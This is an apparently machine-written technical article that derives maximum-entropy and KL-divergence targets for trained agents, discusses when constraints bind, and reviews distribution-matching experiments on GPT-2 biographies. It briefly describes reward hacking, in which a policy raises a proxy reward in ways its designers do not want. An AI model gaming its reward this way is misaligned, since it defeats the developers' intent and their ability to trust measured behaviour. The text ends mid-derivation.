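# Do maximum-entropy and divergence constraints bind the policies of trained AI agents?

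## What it means for a constraint to bind a policy

Maximum-entropy and minimum-divergence methods pick one probability distribution out of the many that meet a stated requirement. Maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed as a principle in 1957, picks the most spread-out one. Minimum divergence picks the one closest to a given distribution. People who train AI agents use both methods to control how often an agent takes a particular action, such as handing a decision to a person, or how far it drifts from an earlier model that its developers trusted. The mathematics determines which distribution the agent should have, but the agent is usually a neural network trained on samples, so its behaviour has to be measured to find out whether it matches.

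### Policies, entropy and KL divergence

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Suppose an agent handles refund claims and can approve a claim, reject it or defer to a person. For one claim, its policy might give 0.6 to approving, 0.3 to rejecting and 0.1 to deferring. These probabilities are the action distribution in that situation, and they may be quite different for another claim. A language model is also a policy, with many more possible actions. Each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, more coarsely, a whole reply.

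Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This goal includes no separate requirement for how the policy spreads probability across actions. If approving a claim gives an average reward of 1.0 and deferring gives 0.9, the best policy approves every time, even though the difference in reward is small. Anyone who wants the agent to defer occasionally has to add that requirement separately.

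Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by the negative of its natural logarithm, H = −Σ p ln p, and is measured in nats. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 90/10 split has 0.325, and an action chosen with certainty has zero. The refund agent's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.898, and the maximum for three actions is 1.099, when all are equally likely. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that researchers use "entropy" for several quantities that are not interchangeable, including the entropy of single actions, of whole sequences of behaviour and of a language model's tokens. The figures here are for single actions.

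Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities over samples from the first: D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose that retraining moves the refund agent from its old probabilities of 0.6 for approving, 0.3 for rejecting and 0.1 for deferring to one third, one sixth and one half. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.511 nats. In the opposite order it is 0.368, so the order has to be stated. The 0.511 is mainly due to deferral, which the old policy did rarely and the new one does half the time. The divergence grows large when the first distribution puts substantial probability where the second has very little, and it is infinite if the second has none there.

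With these two measures it is possible to compare policies that all defer exactly half the time:

| Policy | Approve | Reject | Defer | Entropy (nats) | KL from the old policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Even split of the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.040 | 0.540 |
| Old proportions kept | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.011 | 0.511 |
| Never rejects | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

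Of all the distributions that defer half the time, the one that splits the other half evenly among the remaining actions has the highest entropy, and the one that keeps those actions in their old proportions has the lowest divergence from the old policy. The two methods give different answers because they use different reference distributions. Maximising entropy is a special case of minimising divergence, with the uniform distribution as the reference, because a policy over n actions has a divergence from uniform equal to ln n minus its entropy. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to treat maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as KL-regularised learning with a reference that does not depend on the agent's state.

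### Three kinds of constraint

People state constraints on an agent in at least three ways, and each enters training differently.

One kind of constraint is a required average, such as "defer to a person half the time". In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) give the example of requiring half of a language model's texts to mention a female character. They define a feature that equals 1 when a text does so and 0 otherwise, and require its average under the model to be 0.5. No single text can obey or break this requirement, because it applies to the model's output as a whole. The usual reinforcement-learning reward scores texts one at a time, and Khalifa and colleagues argue that methods built on it cannot enforce such a requirement.

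A second kind of constraint limits average cost. The designers define a cost alongside the reward, add it up over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this among the most popular formulations in the field. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station.

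Limits on averages are awkward in the car example, because a driver wants to reach the charger on every trip. An average cost limit of 1 per episode allows an agent to incur no cost in ninety-nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the next. People often want to limit the probability of a bad event instead, which Wachi and colleagues describe as quite challenging to solve for directly. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits this probability, because the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed that expected number. Holding the expected number to 0.05 therefore holds the probability to 5% or less. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea with a cost function in which each unsafe step adds a little under 1 and each safe step subtracts a small amount. The amounts are set so that keeping the average total at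 or below zero keeps the probability of any unsafe step within the chosen limit. The guarantee is exact when later steps count as much as earlier ones, and slightly off when the training discounts the future. Limiting the probability does not limit the expected number in the same way. An agent that enters unsafe states in 5% of episodes, for twenty steps each time, meets the 5% limit on probability but averages one unsafe step per episode, twenty times the 0.05 limit on the expected number.

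The third kind of constraint limits how far the agent's policy may move, measured by KL divergence, from a reference policy, which is an earlier or trusted one. It doesn't specify any behaviour, and the reward determines the direction of the move. Developers of language models mostly apply it as a KL penalty, which subtracts a chosen multiple of the divergence from the reward without fixing any limit. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train language models on human preferences used this penalty as of 2026. A KL budget does fix a limit, over a whole episode, and it can be impossible to meet together with another constraint even when each looks reasonable alone. If the refund agent makes one decision per episode and its budget is 0.3 nats, every policy in the table that defers half the time exceeds the budget, because the smallest divergence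 among them is 0.511 nats.

A prohibition requires an action to have probability zero, and each kind of constraint can express this. A required average can express "never approve a claim without a receipt" by setting the average of a feature that marks such approvals to 0. Khalifa and colleagues similarly express the rule that every text must be about sports as an average of exactly 1. A cost limit can express a prohibition by setting a threshold of zero on a cost that is never negative, since any chance of a violation would push the average above zero. A limit on departure from a reference policy prohibits an action if the reference policy gives it probability zero and the budget is finite.

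A language model's output layer ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero, so training alone can make a forbidden output less likely but cannot rule it out. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 decisions will probably show no violations in a test of a few hundred, but it will break the rule about ten times in 100,000 decisions.

### When a constraint binds

In optimisation, a constraint binds if removing it would change the solution. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a rule binds whoever is subject to it. Telgen (1978), in *Redundant and Non-Binding Constraints in Linear Programming Problems*, distinguishes two kinds of constraint that can be removed without changing the solution. A redundant constraint, such as "defer with a probability of at least zero", excludes nothing that the other constraints allow, whatever the objective. A non-binding constraint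 excludes some options, but none that would be optimal without it. For example, a $10,000 ceiling on daily refunds is non-binding if the best policy pays out $2,000 a day.

Earlier authors had called a constraint binding when the optimal solution sits exactly at its limit. Telgen objected that removing such a constraint may have no effect on the solution. He also pointed out that whether a constraint is non-binding depends on which other constraints are present. Several constraints can meet at one optimum so that removing any one of them leaves the solution unchanged, but removing all of them changes it. An agent trained under a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and a cost limit could plausibly be in this position, and an experimenter who switched them off one at a time would wrongly conclude that each was useless.

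Nonbinding constraints are common, and people add them on purpose. *Techniques for Removing Nonbinding Constraints and Extraneous Variables from Linear Programming Problems* notes that analysts tend to include them "for fear of excluding necessary constraints", and that they increase computation without changing the optimum. This is a sensible precaution, but it becomes a problem when someone takes the agent's good behaviour as proof that the constraint produced it.

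When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, the solver identifies which constraints bind by computing a Lagrange multiplier for each one. The multiplier is a penalty per unit of violation, and it is zero when the constraint has slack. Training a neural network gives no comparable guarantee of which constraints bind. The direct test is to train the network with and without the constraint and compare the action distributions. Two runs with identical settings also differ somewhat, so the comparison needs several runs of each.

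### Four questions to put to each method

1. Satisfaction: does the trained policy meet the constraint?
2. Binding: would the policy differ without it?
3. Response: when someone changes the stated number, does behaviour move by the right amount?
4. Transfer: does the constraint still hold in situations that training did not include?

Most published evaluations report satisfaction in some form, because it takes only a count. It is also the easiest of the four to pass by luck. Suppose that half of all refund claims are routine and half are hard, and that the agent earns 1 for a right decision, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for deferring. On routine claims it is right 95% of the time, which is worth 0.80 per claim, so it decides them. On hard claims it is right 60% of the time, which is worth −0.60, so it defers. Trained on reward alone, the agent defers on exactly half of its claims.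 Now the developers add the requirement to defer half the time. The measured rate is 50% and the constraint passes on satisfaction. It fails on binding, since the same policy would have come out without it. (It also holds with equality, which is Telgen's objection to the older definition.)

The binding test alone cannot show whether this constraint is idle or broken, for example because a programming error left it out of the training objective. Developers can find out by changing the required deferral rate. If they require 70%, a working constraint forces the agent to defer on two fifths of the routine claims as well, at a loss of 0.80 each, while a broken one leaves the rate at 50%. Some changes should have no effect even if the constraint works. If the requirement had been "at least half", lowering it to "at least 30%" should not change the rate, because the agent gains by deferring on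 more than 30% of claims. Changing it to "exactly 30%" should lower the rate, and the agent would have to decide some hard claims at a loss.

### Three places where a constraint can be lost

The target distribution, which solves the stated problem, may not express the designers' intention. Wachi and colleagues divide the work into formulating the problem and then optimising the policy, and even perfect optimisation does not correct a mistake in the formulation. For example, very different policies can satisfy the constraint "defer half the time". The agent that sorts claims into routine and hard satisfies it with zero entropy on every claim, and so does an agent that flips a coin on each one. A manager who wants a random sample of claims for audit needs the coin flips, while one who wants human judgment on the hard cases needs the sorting. All four questions take the stated constraint as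 given, so an agent can pass them all and still do the wrong thing. The reward can also misstate the intention, and training may then produce reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward used in training in ways that do not serve what the designers want.

Training may also miss a target that was right. Khalifa and colleagues deliberately separate this failure from choosing the wrong target. They first work out the target distribution, then train a model to approximate it. They report separately how close the model's averages come to the required ones, how far the model is from the target, and how far it has moved from the original model. They need separate measures because a model can match the required averages exactly and still be far from the target. Suppose the refund agent's target is the distribution that keeps the old proportions, but training produces the policy that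 never rejects. The deferral rate is exactly 50%, as required, but the divergence of the target from the trained policy is infinite, because the target rejects one time in six and the policy never does.

Finally, deployment may differ from training. A constraint on an average covers only the mix of situations over which the average was taken. If hard claims fall from half of the total to a fifth, the refund agent's deferral rate falls to 20% without any change in the network. The policy can also behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Lambert recounts a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which the training used absolute directions and the test used relative ones. The starting model got 80.8% of the steps right in the relative version. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while supervised training on example answers lowered it to 1.3%. Chu and colleagues measured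 accuracy and placed no constraint on the model's action distribution, but a deferral rate measured only on familiar inputs could also change unexpectedly on unfamiliar ones.

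## Turning a stated expectation into a target distribution

A requirement such as "defer half the time" fixes one number and leaves the rest of the policy open. Minimizing divergence determines the rest, and the resulting distribution becomes the training target. The method grew out of statistics. Csiszár recounts in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics* that Kullback and Leibler explicitly introduced the divergence in 1951, and that Kullback had built a unified approach to hypothesis testing on it by 1959. Csiszár's papers of 1975 and 1984 developed much of the later theory.

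### Deriving the target

Suppose an agent can defer to a person, take action A or take action B. Its reference policy defers with probability 0.2, takes A with probability 0.5 and takes B with probability 0.3. A person requires it to defer with probability 0.5. Any split of the remaining 0.5 between A and B meets this requirement.

Write Q(x) for the reference probability of action x and P(x) for its new probability. Let f(x) be the feature that the requirement is about, which here equals 1 for deferring and 0 for the other actions, and let m be its required average. The problem is to

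minimise Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), subject to Σ P(x) f(x) = m and Σ P(x) = 1.

The Lagrangian turns the two conditions into terms of the objective, each with its own multiplier:

L = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) − λ(Σ P(x) f(x) − m) − ν(Σ P(x) − 1).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each P(x) is zero, so ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1 − λf(x) − ν = 0. Solving for P(x) gives Q(x) multiplied by e^(λf(x)) and by a constant that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the constant has to be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of Q(x)e^(λf(x)) over all actions:

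P(x) = Q(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z.

This is exponential tilting. The required average, m, determines λ, the only remaining unknown. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a closed-form solution for a yes/no feature. If the reference has the feature with probability q, then λ = ln(m/(1−m)) + ln((1−q)/q), which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. In the example, the odds of deferring go from 1:4 to 1:1, so λ = ln 4, or about 1.386, and the tilt multiplies the weight of deferring by 4.

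| | Defer | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| After multiplying by e^(λf) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| After dividing by Z = 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 1 |

The divergence from the reference is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or 0.223 nats.

A zero derivative only identifies P as a candidate for the minimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves without calculus that P is the minimum. The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is λf(x) − ln Z, and its average is λm − ln Z under every distribution that meets the requirement, so any such distribution R satisfies D(R‖Q) = D(R‖P) + D(P‖Q). Because D(R‖P) is never negative and is zero only when R equals P, P alone has the lowest divergence from Q among these distributions. For instance, splitting the remaining half evenly between A and B gives a distribution that has a divergence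 of 0.239 nats from Q, which is the minimum of 0.223 plus the even split's divergence of 0.016 from P.

With several requirements, the exponent becomes a sum of the features, each multiplied by its own multiplier. The multipliers usually have no closed form, so people find them numerically. Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the original language model, weight each text by the exponential of its weighted features, and adjust the multipliers until the weighted averages match the required ones. They stop when the squared error, summed over the requirements, is below 0.01. With a single requirement of 0.5, they would therefore stop at an average of 0.41. Some of the gap between a stated number and a trained model's behaviour can thus arise before training begins.

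An agent also meets many situations, and the person may care only about the average across them. If the agent's actions don't affect which situations come up, minimising the average divergence gives the same multiplier in every situation. Suppose half of the cases are routine, with a reference deferral rate of 0.1, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.3. Multiplying the weight of deferring by 4.58 in both raises the rates to 0.34 and 0.66, which average 0.5, with an average divergence of 0.243 nats. Requiring a rate of 0.5 on each kind of case is a different constraint with a different target, and it raises the average divergence to 0.299 nats.

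### Maximum entropy as the case of a uniform reference

The same derivation covers Jaynes's method, which minimizes divergence from a uniform reference. A uniform reference over the three actions gives deferring a probability of 1/3. Doubling the weight of deferring, which corresponds to a multiplier of ln 2, and renormalizing raises that probability to 0.5 and leaves 0.25 each for A and B.

This answer depends on how the designers list the actions. Suppose they split B in two, for example into rejecting a claim with an explanation and rejecting it without one. The uniform reference now covers four actions, and the solution gives 0.5 to deferring and one sixth to each of the others. The probability of A falls from 0.25 to about 0.167, although nobody asked to change it. If the trusted policy is the reference instead, the two versions of B share the 0.3 that it gives to B, and A stays at 0.3125.

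### Extreme and impossible requirements

Csiszár and Shields (2004) prove in *Information Theory and Statistics* that the target exists and is unique if the set of actions is finite, the reference gives each action a positive probability, and at least one distribution meets all the required averages. The target is unique because the divergence is strictly convex. If two distributions tied for the minimum, an equal mixture of them would also meet the requirements and have a lower divergence than either.

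A finite multiplier exists when the required average lies strictly between the feature's lowest and highest values, but not when it equals either one. If the person requires the agent always to defer, even a multiplier of 10 leaves it acting alone about once in 5,500 decisions. The target is then the limit as the multiplier grows without bound, and its divergence from the original policy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If the person forbids deferring, the multiplier goes to minus infinity and the target gives A probability 0.625 and B probability 0.375. Csiszár and Shields write such targets as a tilted distribution over the permitted actions, with zero probability for the rest. When a list of requirements mixes prohibitions with intermediate rates, Khalifa and colleagues cap the multipliers instead. This approximates the target well but leaves the forbidden outputs a small probability, because the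 multipliers are finite.

Forbidding deferral and raising its probability to one half both give a KL divergence of ln 1.25, or about 0.223 nats, from the old policy. Many people would consider forbidding deferral a much more serious change. KL divergence measures how improbable the new behaviour would be under the old policy, which can be a poor guide to how much the change matters.

Tilting cannot introduce an action that the reference never takes, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If the reference never defers, no multiplier can make the agent defer half the time.

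Requirements can also contradict each other. No policy can defer with probability 0.5 and take A with probability 0.6, since these sum to 1.1. A numerical search may still return probabilities close to 0.45 and 0.55, because their summed squared error of about 0.005 is within the tolerance that Khalifa and colleagues used. A developer who checked only that the search had finished would not notice the contradiction.

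For a requirement such as "at least half", the multiplier must be zero or positive. If the reference already defers 60% of the time, the multiplier is zero, so the target is the same as the reference and the constraint does not bind.

### Maximising reward minus a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually start from a reward r(x) instead of a required average. They choose a penalty coefficient β and maximise

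J(P) = Σ P(x) r(x) − β D(P‖Q).

To find the best policy, define the tilted distribution T(x) = Q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the divergence of P from T gives

D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q) − (1/β) Σ P(x) r(x) + ln Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives J(P) = β ln Z − β D(P‖T). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when P equals T. The best policy is therefore the reference tilted by the reward, with 1/β in place of λ. Control theorists had this result by the 2000s, and Dymetman remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

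The constrained and penalised problems have solutions of the same form, but the multiplier is set differently in each. In the constrained problem, λ is solved for so that the deferral rate equals 0.5. In the penalised problem, a person chooses β, and the resulting rate need not equal any stated number. The table shows how often the best policy defers if deferring earns a reward of 1 and other actions earn nothing.

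| β | Reference defers 0.05 | Reference defers 0.2 | Reference defers 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.721 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

A coefficient β of 0.721 (1/ln 4) produces the required 0.5 for one reference policy but misses it badly for the other two. Dymetman writes that β "has no transparent meaning" and gives the example of a target rate of 0.9, which requires a β of 0.23 if the reference rate is 0.1 and 0.45 if it is 0.5. If the reference rate is already 0.9, β must be infinite. Dymetman suggests estimating the reference rate from samples, then calculating the β that gives the desired rate. This works for a single yes/no reward, but it cannot bring the rate below the reference rate unless the reward changes sign, because a positive β always tilts the policy towards the rewarded action.

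Other rewards also change the deferral rate. If β stays at 0.721 and taking A earns an added reward of 0.5, the weight of A doubles from 0.5 to 1, the weights sum to 2.1, and the deferral rate drops from 0.50 to 0.38. A developer who keeps "defer half the time" as a constraint has to solve for its multiplier again, which raises the factor on deferring from 4 to 6.5 and keeps the rate at 0.50. Methods for constrained reinforcement learning make this kind of correction by learning the multiplier during training.

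Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that outputs with equal rewards keep their reference proportions under the penalised optimum. They note that developers do not always include an explicit KL penalty, but still consider the tilted policy a reasonable model of the result, because training starts at the reference and rarely runs to convergence. The derivation supports a stronger claim for a penalised objective, namely that the tilted policy is the optimum. Without the penalty, and with a reward of 1 for every correct answer, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that preserves the reference's variety. Training may well stop close to the reference, but the objective no longer favours the tilted policy over others at the same distance from it.

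### Using a rule for belief as a rule for action

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed maximum entropy as a way to assign probabilities from partial knowledge. He called the result the least biased estimate possible, "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". On this view, someone who knows only the average of a quantity should assume nothing else about its distribution.

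This is contested even as a rule for belief. The statistician Cosma Shalizi rejects it as a general prescription in his notebook page *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). One of his objections is that neither logic nor probability theory supports setting the expected value equal to an observed average. He gives the example of random-graph models whose expected value lies between two likely kinds of outcome, so the model almost never produces anything like the observation it was fitted to.

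The objection about observed averages mostly goes away when the method is used to control an agent, because someone who requires a deferral rate of 0.5 is setting that number and infers nothing from it. But Jaynes's justification goes away too, because a designer choosing a policy isn't estimating an unknown distribution and so has no missing information to be noncommittal about. Shalizi's example also has a counterpart in control, since a policy that pays refunds of either $0 or $100 can meet a required average of $50 without ever paying $50.

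Another justification comes from the conditional limit theorem, a strong form of the Gibbs conditioning principle. Suppose the reference policy makes many large batches of independent decisions, and we keep only the batches in which at least half are deferrals. Csiszár shows that any fixed number of decisions from a remaining batch behave almost like independent draws from the tilted distribution, and that the approximation becomes exact as the batches grow. For example, in a batch with exactly half deferrals, a decision picked at random is a deferral with probability 0.5, and otherwise it is A or B in the old proportion of 5 to 3. The decisions are not quite independent, because each deferral leaves fewer for the rest of the batch. After one deferral in such a batch of ten, the next decision is a deferral with probability 4/9, but in a batch of 1,000 the probability is 499/999.

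The theorem also converts the divergence in nats into a bound on probability. The chance that the reference policy defers on at least half of 100 independent decisions is at most e^(−22.3), about two in ten billion. Shalizi uses the same mathematics to argue that maximum entropy, where it works, is "a short-cut for exact probability calculations". For an agent, the tilted policy reproduces what the reference policy would do in the rare batches where it happened to meet the requirement. That is a good reason to use the tilted policy if the developers would be content with those batches. The theorem does not show that they should be, because the extra deferrals may not fall on the cases where a person's judgment would help.

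In practice, the better defence of the tilted policy is that it changes nothing beyond what the person asked for. Its divergence from the reference is the sum of three parts, which come from changing how often the agent defers, how it defers, and how it chooses between A and B when it doesn't defer. The requirement fixes the first part, and minimising the total makes the other two zero. If the developers have tested how the reference policy chooses between A and B, their results still apply whenever the new policy doesn't defer. For a yes/no requirement, reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same target. A different type of measure can give a different target. Minimising the squared differences between probabilities, for example, would take 0.15 from both A and B, leaving them at 0.35 and 0.15 and changing their ratio from 5:3 to 7:3.

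However, "nothing beyond" applies only to behaviour within each group, and anything correlated with the feature changes with it. For example, suppose half of a model's texts must mention a female character, but only 20% of the reference model's texts do. If 60% of the texts that mention one are about family life, compared with 20% of the others, meeting the requirement raises the share of texts about family life from 28% to 40%. A developer who objects to this has to notice it and add a second requirement that holds the share at 28%. The method also preserves the reference policy's faults. If the agent was wrong to favour A over B, it still favours A in the same proportion. This makes the defence weaker for maximum entropy, because uniform policies are rarely tested or trusted.

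Minimum divergence also takes no account of why people wanted the deferrals. Consider again the refund agent for which deciding a routine claim is worth 0.80 on average, deciding a hard claim is worth −0.60 and deferring is worth nothing. Half of the claims are routine, and the reference policy defers on 20% of each kind. Three policies that all defer on half of the claims give very different results:

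| Policy | Defers on routine claims | Defers on hard claims | Average value per claim | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted by the deferral requirement alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.223 |
| Also tilted by the value of deciding, with β = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.419 |
| Defers on all hard claims and no others | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The policy closest to the reference loses most of the value the agent could have produced. Developers who trust their estimates of that value should accept the larger divergence, but if the estimates come from a proxy reward that the agent might exploit, staying close to a tested policy may be worth the loss.

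## Training a language model to match the target distribution

Khalifa and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a stated proportion carries through to a trained policy. They started with GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model, and trained it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies it then wrote were about women. They required, for example, that half be about women, worked out the minimum-divergence target, trained the model towards it and counted the results. The experiments date from 2020 and the model was small even then, so the size of the errors is mostly of historical interest, but their causes are more general.

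### From the stated proportion to a trained policy

The first step is to fit the multiplier λ to samples from the original model. Khalifa and colleagues used 20,000 samples and identified those about women by their share of female pronouns. Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% requires a λ of about 2.53, which gives each biography of a woman a weight of 12.5 and any other text a weight of 1.

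Multiplying each text's original probability by its weight gives the unnormalised target, U(x) = Q(x)e^(λf(x)). U is easy to compute for any finished text, and the ratio of U for any two texts equals the ratio of their target probabilities. But U doesn't provide a way to generate texts, because a language model writes token by token, and choosing the first token in the right proportion would require adding up U over every text that could follow.

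The last step therefore trains a policy π that can write texts and comes close to the target. The algorithm is distributional policy gradient, which Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019. It repeats four operations:

1. Draw a text x from a sampling model S, which is the original model at first.
2. Compute the text's importance weight, U(x)/S(x).
3. Change the parameters of π in the direction that raises ln π(x), by an amount proportional to the weight.
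4. From time to time, estimate whether π is now closer to the target than S is. If so, replace S with a copy of π.

Dividing by S(x) corrects for drawing the texts from S rather than the target. At first the weights are 12.5 and 1, as before. Once S has changed, texts it produces too often get low weights, and texts it produces too rarely get high ones. When π and S both equal the target, all the weights are equal and the updates cancel out on average. Replacing S matters most for rare features, because the original model hardly ever produces examples to learn from. When Khalifa and colleagues left S fixed, training was much slower, and the difference was larger for rarer required words.

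### Stated and measured proportions

| Requirements imposed together | Feature | Stated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Women and sports | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
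| Women and art | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Women and business | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Women and science | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The 50% requirement for women clearly binds, since their share rises fivefold, but the policy doesn't satisfy it. Imposed alone, the requirement raised the share from 7.4% to 36.7%, which is 69% of the way to 50%. The tolerance in fitting the multiplier could explain up to 10 of the missing 13.3 points, but it probably explains very few. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, later sampled almost exactly from a target fitted in the same way for biographies of scientists, and estimated the share of women at 49.5%. That leaves the training of the policy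 as the main cause of the shortfall. Khalifa and colleagues tried only one required share for women, so their results can't show how far the measured share would move if the required share changed.

Features that were rarer before training fell further short of their target. When the target was for every biography to be about someone in a given profession, the professions ranked in the same order before and after training, from sports (17.5% before, 92.9% after) down to science (1.2% before, 74.7% after).

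In the experiment with four professions, the required shares add up to 100%, so the target has no room for biographies that match none of the professions unless some biographies count under two. At least 57% of the original model's biographies matched none, and at least 26% still did after training. If no biography counts twice, the 10% requirement for business also binds, even though the original share was already 10.9%. The other three requirements leave only 10% for business and unmatched biographies together, so without the business requirement, the target's share of business biographies would fall to about 1.6%. As Telgen points out, whether a constraint binds depends on which others are present.

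### Why the policy misses a correct target

Sampling noise is one reason. In a batch of 2,048 texts from the original model, roughly 150 are about women, which is enough to learn from. Only 0.14%, or about three per batch, are about women scientists, yet in the experiment on women and science such texts have to make up half of the target distribution. The early updates therefore depend heavily on which three are sampled.

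In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) reduced this noise with a standard technique from reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the technique subtracts the average weight from every weight, which makes single updates less erratic without changing the average update. In a task that required the word "amazing" in every text, with batches of 256, the corrected version included the word in 50% of texts after a million samples, a rate the uncorrected version never reached. The correction did much less to help the model meet a required proportion. When half of the biographies had to be about women, it reduced the estimated divergence from the target from 0.74 to 0.33 nats, but a scaled score for meeting the requirement rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

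The policy may also be unable to represent the target. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues trained a model without importance weights. They generated a million texts, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and trained GPT-2 on about 4,100 of them by ordinary imitation. The version that best predicted held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its own texts. Further training raised the rate, but by then the model was memorising its examples. The small training set could explain part of this result.

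In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove that for some models and requirements, no efficient token-by-token model matches the target exactly. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. In their construction, the original model writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the requirement accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the target would write only solvable puzzles, so it would have to recognise a solvable puzzle before writing the solution. This is a worst case, and the proof does not estimate the error for a requirement as simple as a female pronoun.

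Both directions of the divergence have their minimum at the target, so the choice between them affects which errors remain only when training falls short of it. Distributional policy gradient minimises the forward divergence, D(P‖π), which averages over the target's texts. It penalises a policy heavily for rarely writing what the target often contains, but only lightly for writing other things as well. If a policy leaves out a compulsory word 31% of the time, this adds just 0.37 nats. The same omissions make the reverse divergence, D(π‖P), infinite, because the target never leaves the word out. The reverse divergence penalises lost variety less. If a policy endlessly repeats one permitted sentence with a target probability of one in a million, the reverse divergence is 13.8 nats, while the forward divergence is infinite.

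Reinforcement learning often narrows current reasoning models to a single way of solving a problem, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reverse direction. The paper's derivation suggests another cause, the lack of an entropy term. Without one, the implied target puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, so a policy that matched it in either direction would be just as narrow.

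DMPO draws a group of answers to each question, gives them target probabilities proportional to the exponential of their rewards, and penalises the squared difference between these targets and the policy's probabilities. On a text benchmark of hard optimisation problems, it raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show that the policy now produces answers in the target proportions. There is reason to doubt that it does, because DMPO uses the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short answers. If the target makes one 100-token answer twice as probable as another of the same length, a policy that matches the target on this measure is 2^100 times as likely to produce the first answer as the second.

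### Distribution matching compared with a KL penalty

Maximising a reward minus a KL penalty also trains a policy towards a target, the original model reweighted to favour high-reward texts, but it minimises the reverse divergence. Korbak and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks that each required every text to have a particular feature. The divergences are estimates of D(P‖π) in nats, where P is the original model restricted to texts with that feature. The distribution-matching runs include the noise correction.

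| Required in every text | KL penalty: texts that comply | KL penalty: divergence | Distribution matching: texts that comply | Distribution matching: divergence | Untrained model: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 82% | 4.56 | 69% | 2.10 | 6.02 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 68% | 0.00 | 77% | 2.21 | 8.54 |
| A science word | 100% | 6.1 | 54% | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| A politics word | 100% | 8.46 | 49% | 2.01 | 2.65 |
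| Positive sentiment | 98% | 5.70 | 60% | 1.67 | 2.06 |
| Negative sentiment | 95% | 6.12 | 51% | 1.66 | 2.14 |

The KL-penalised policies obey the requirement more often in five of the six tasks, yet in four of them they end up further from the target than the untrained model. An identity that Kim and colleagues prove explains how this can happen. If a is the share of texts that comply and π′ is the policy left after discarding the rest, then

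D(P‖π) = D(P‖π′) − ln a.

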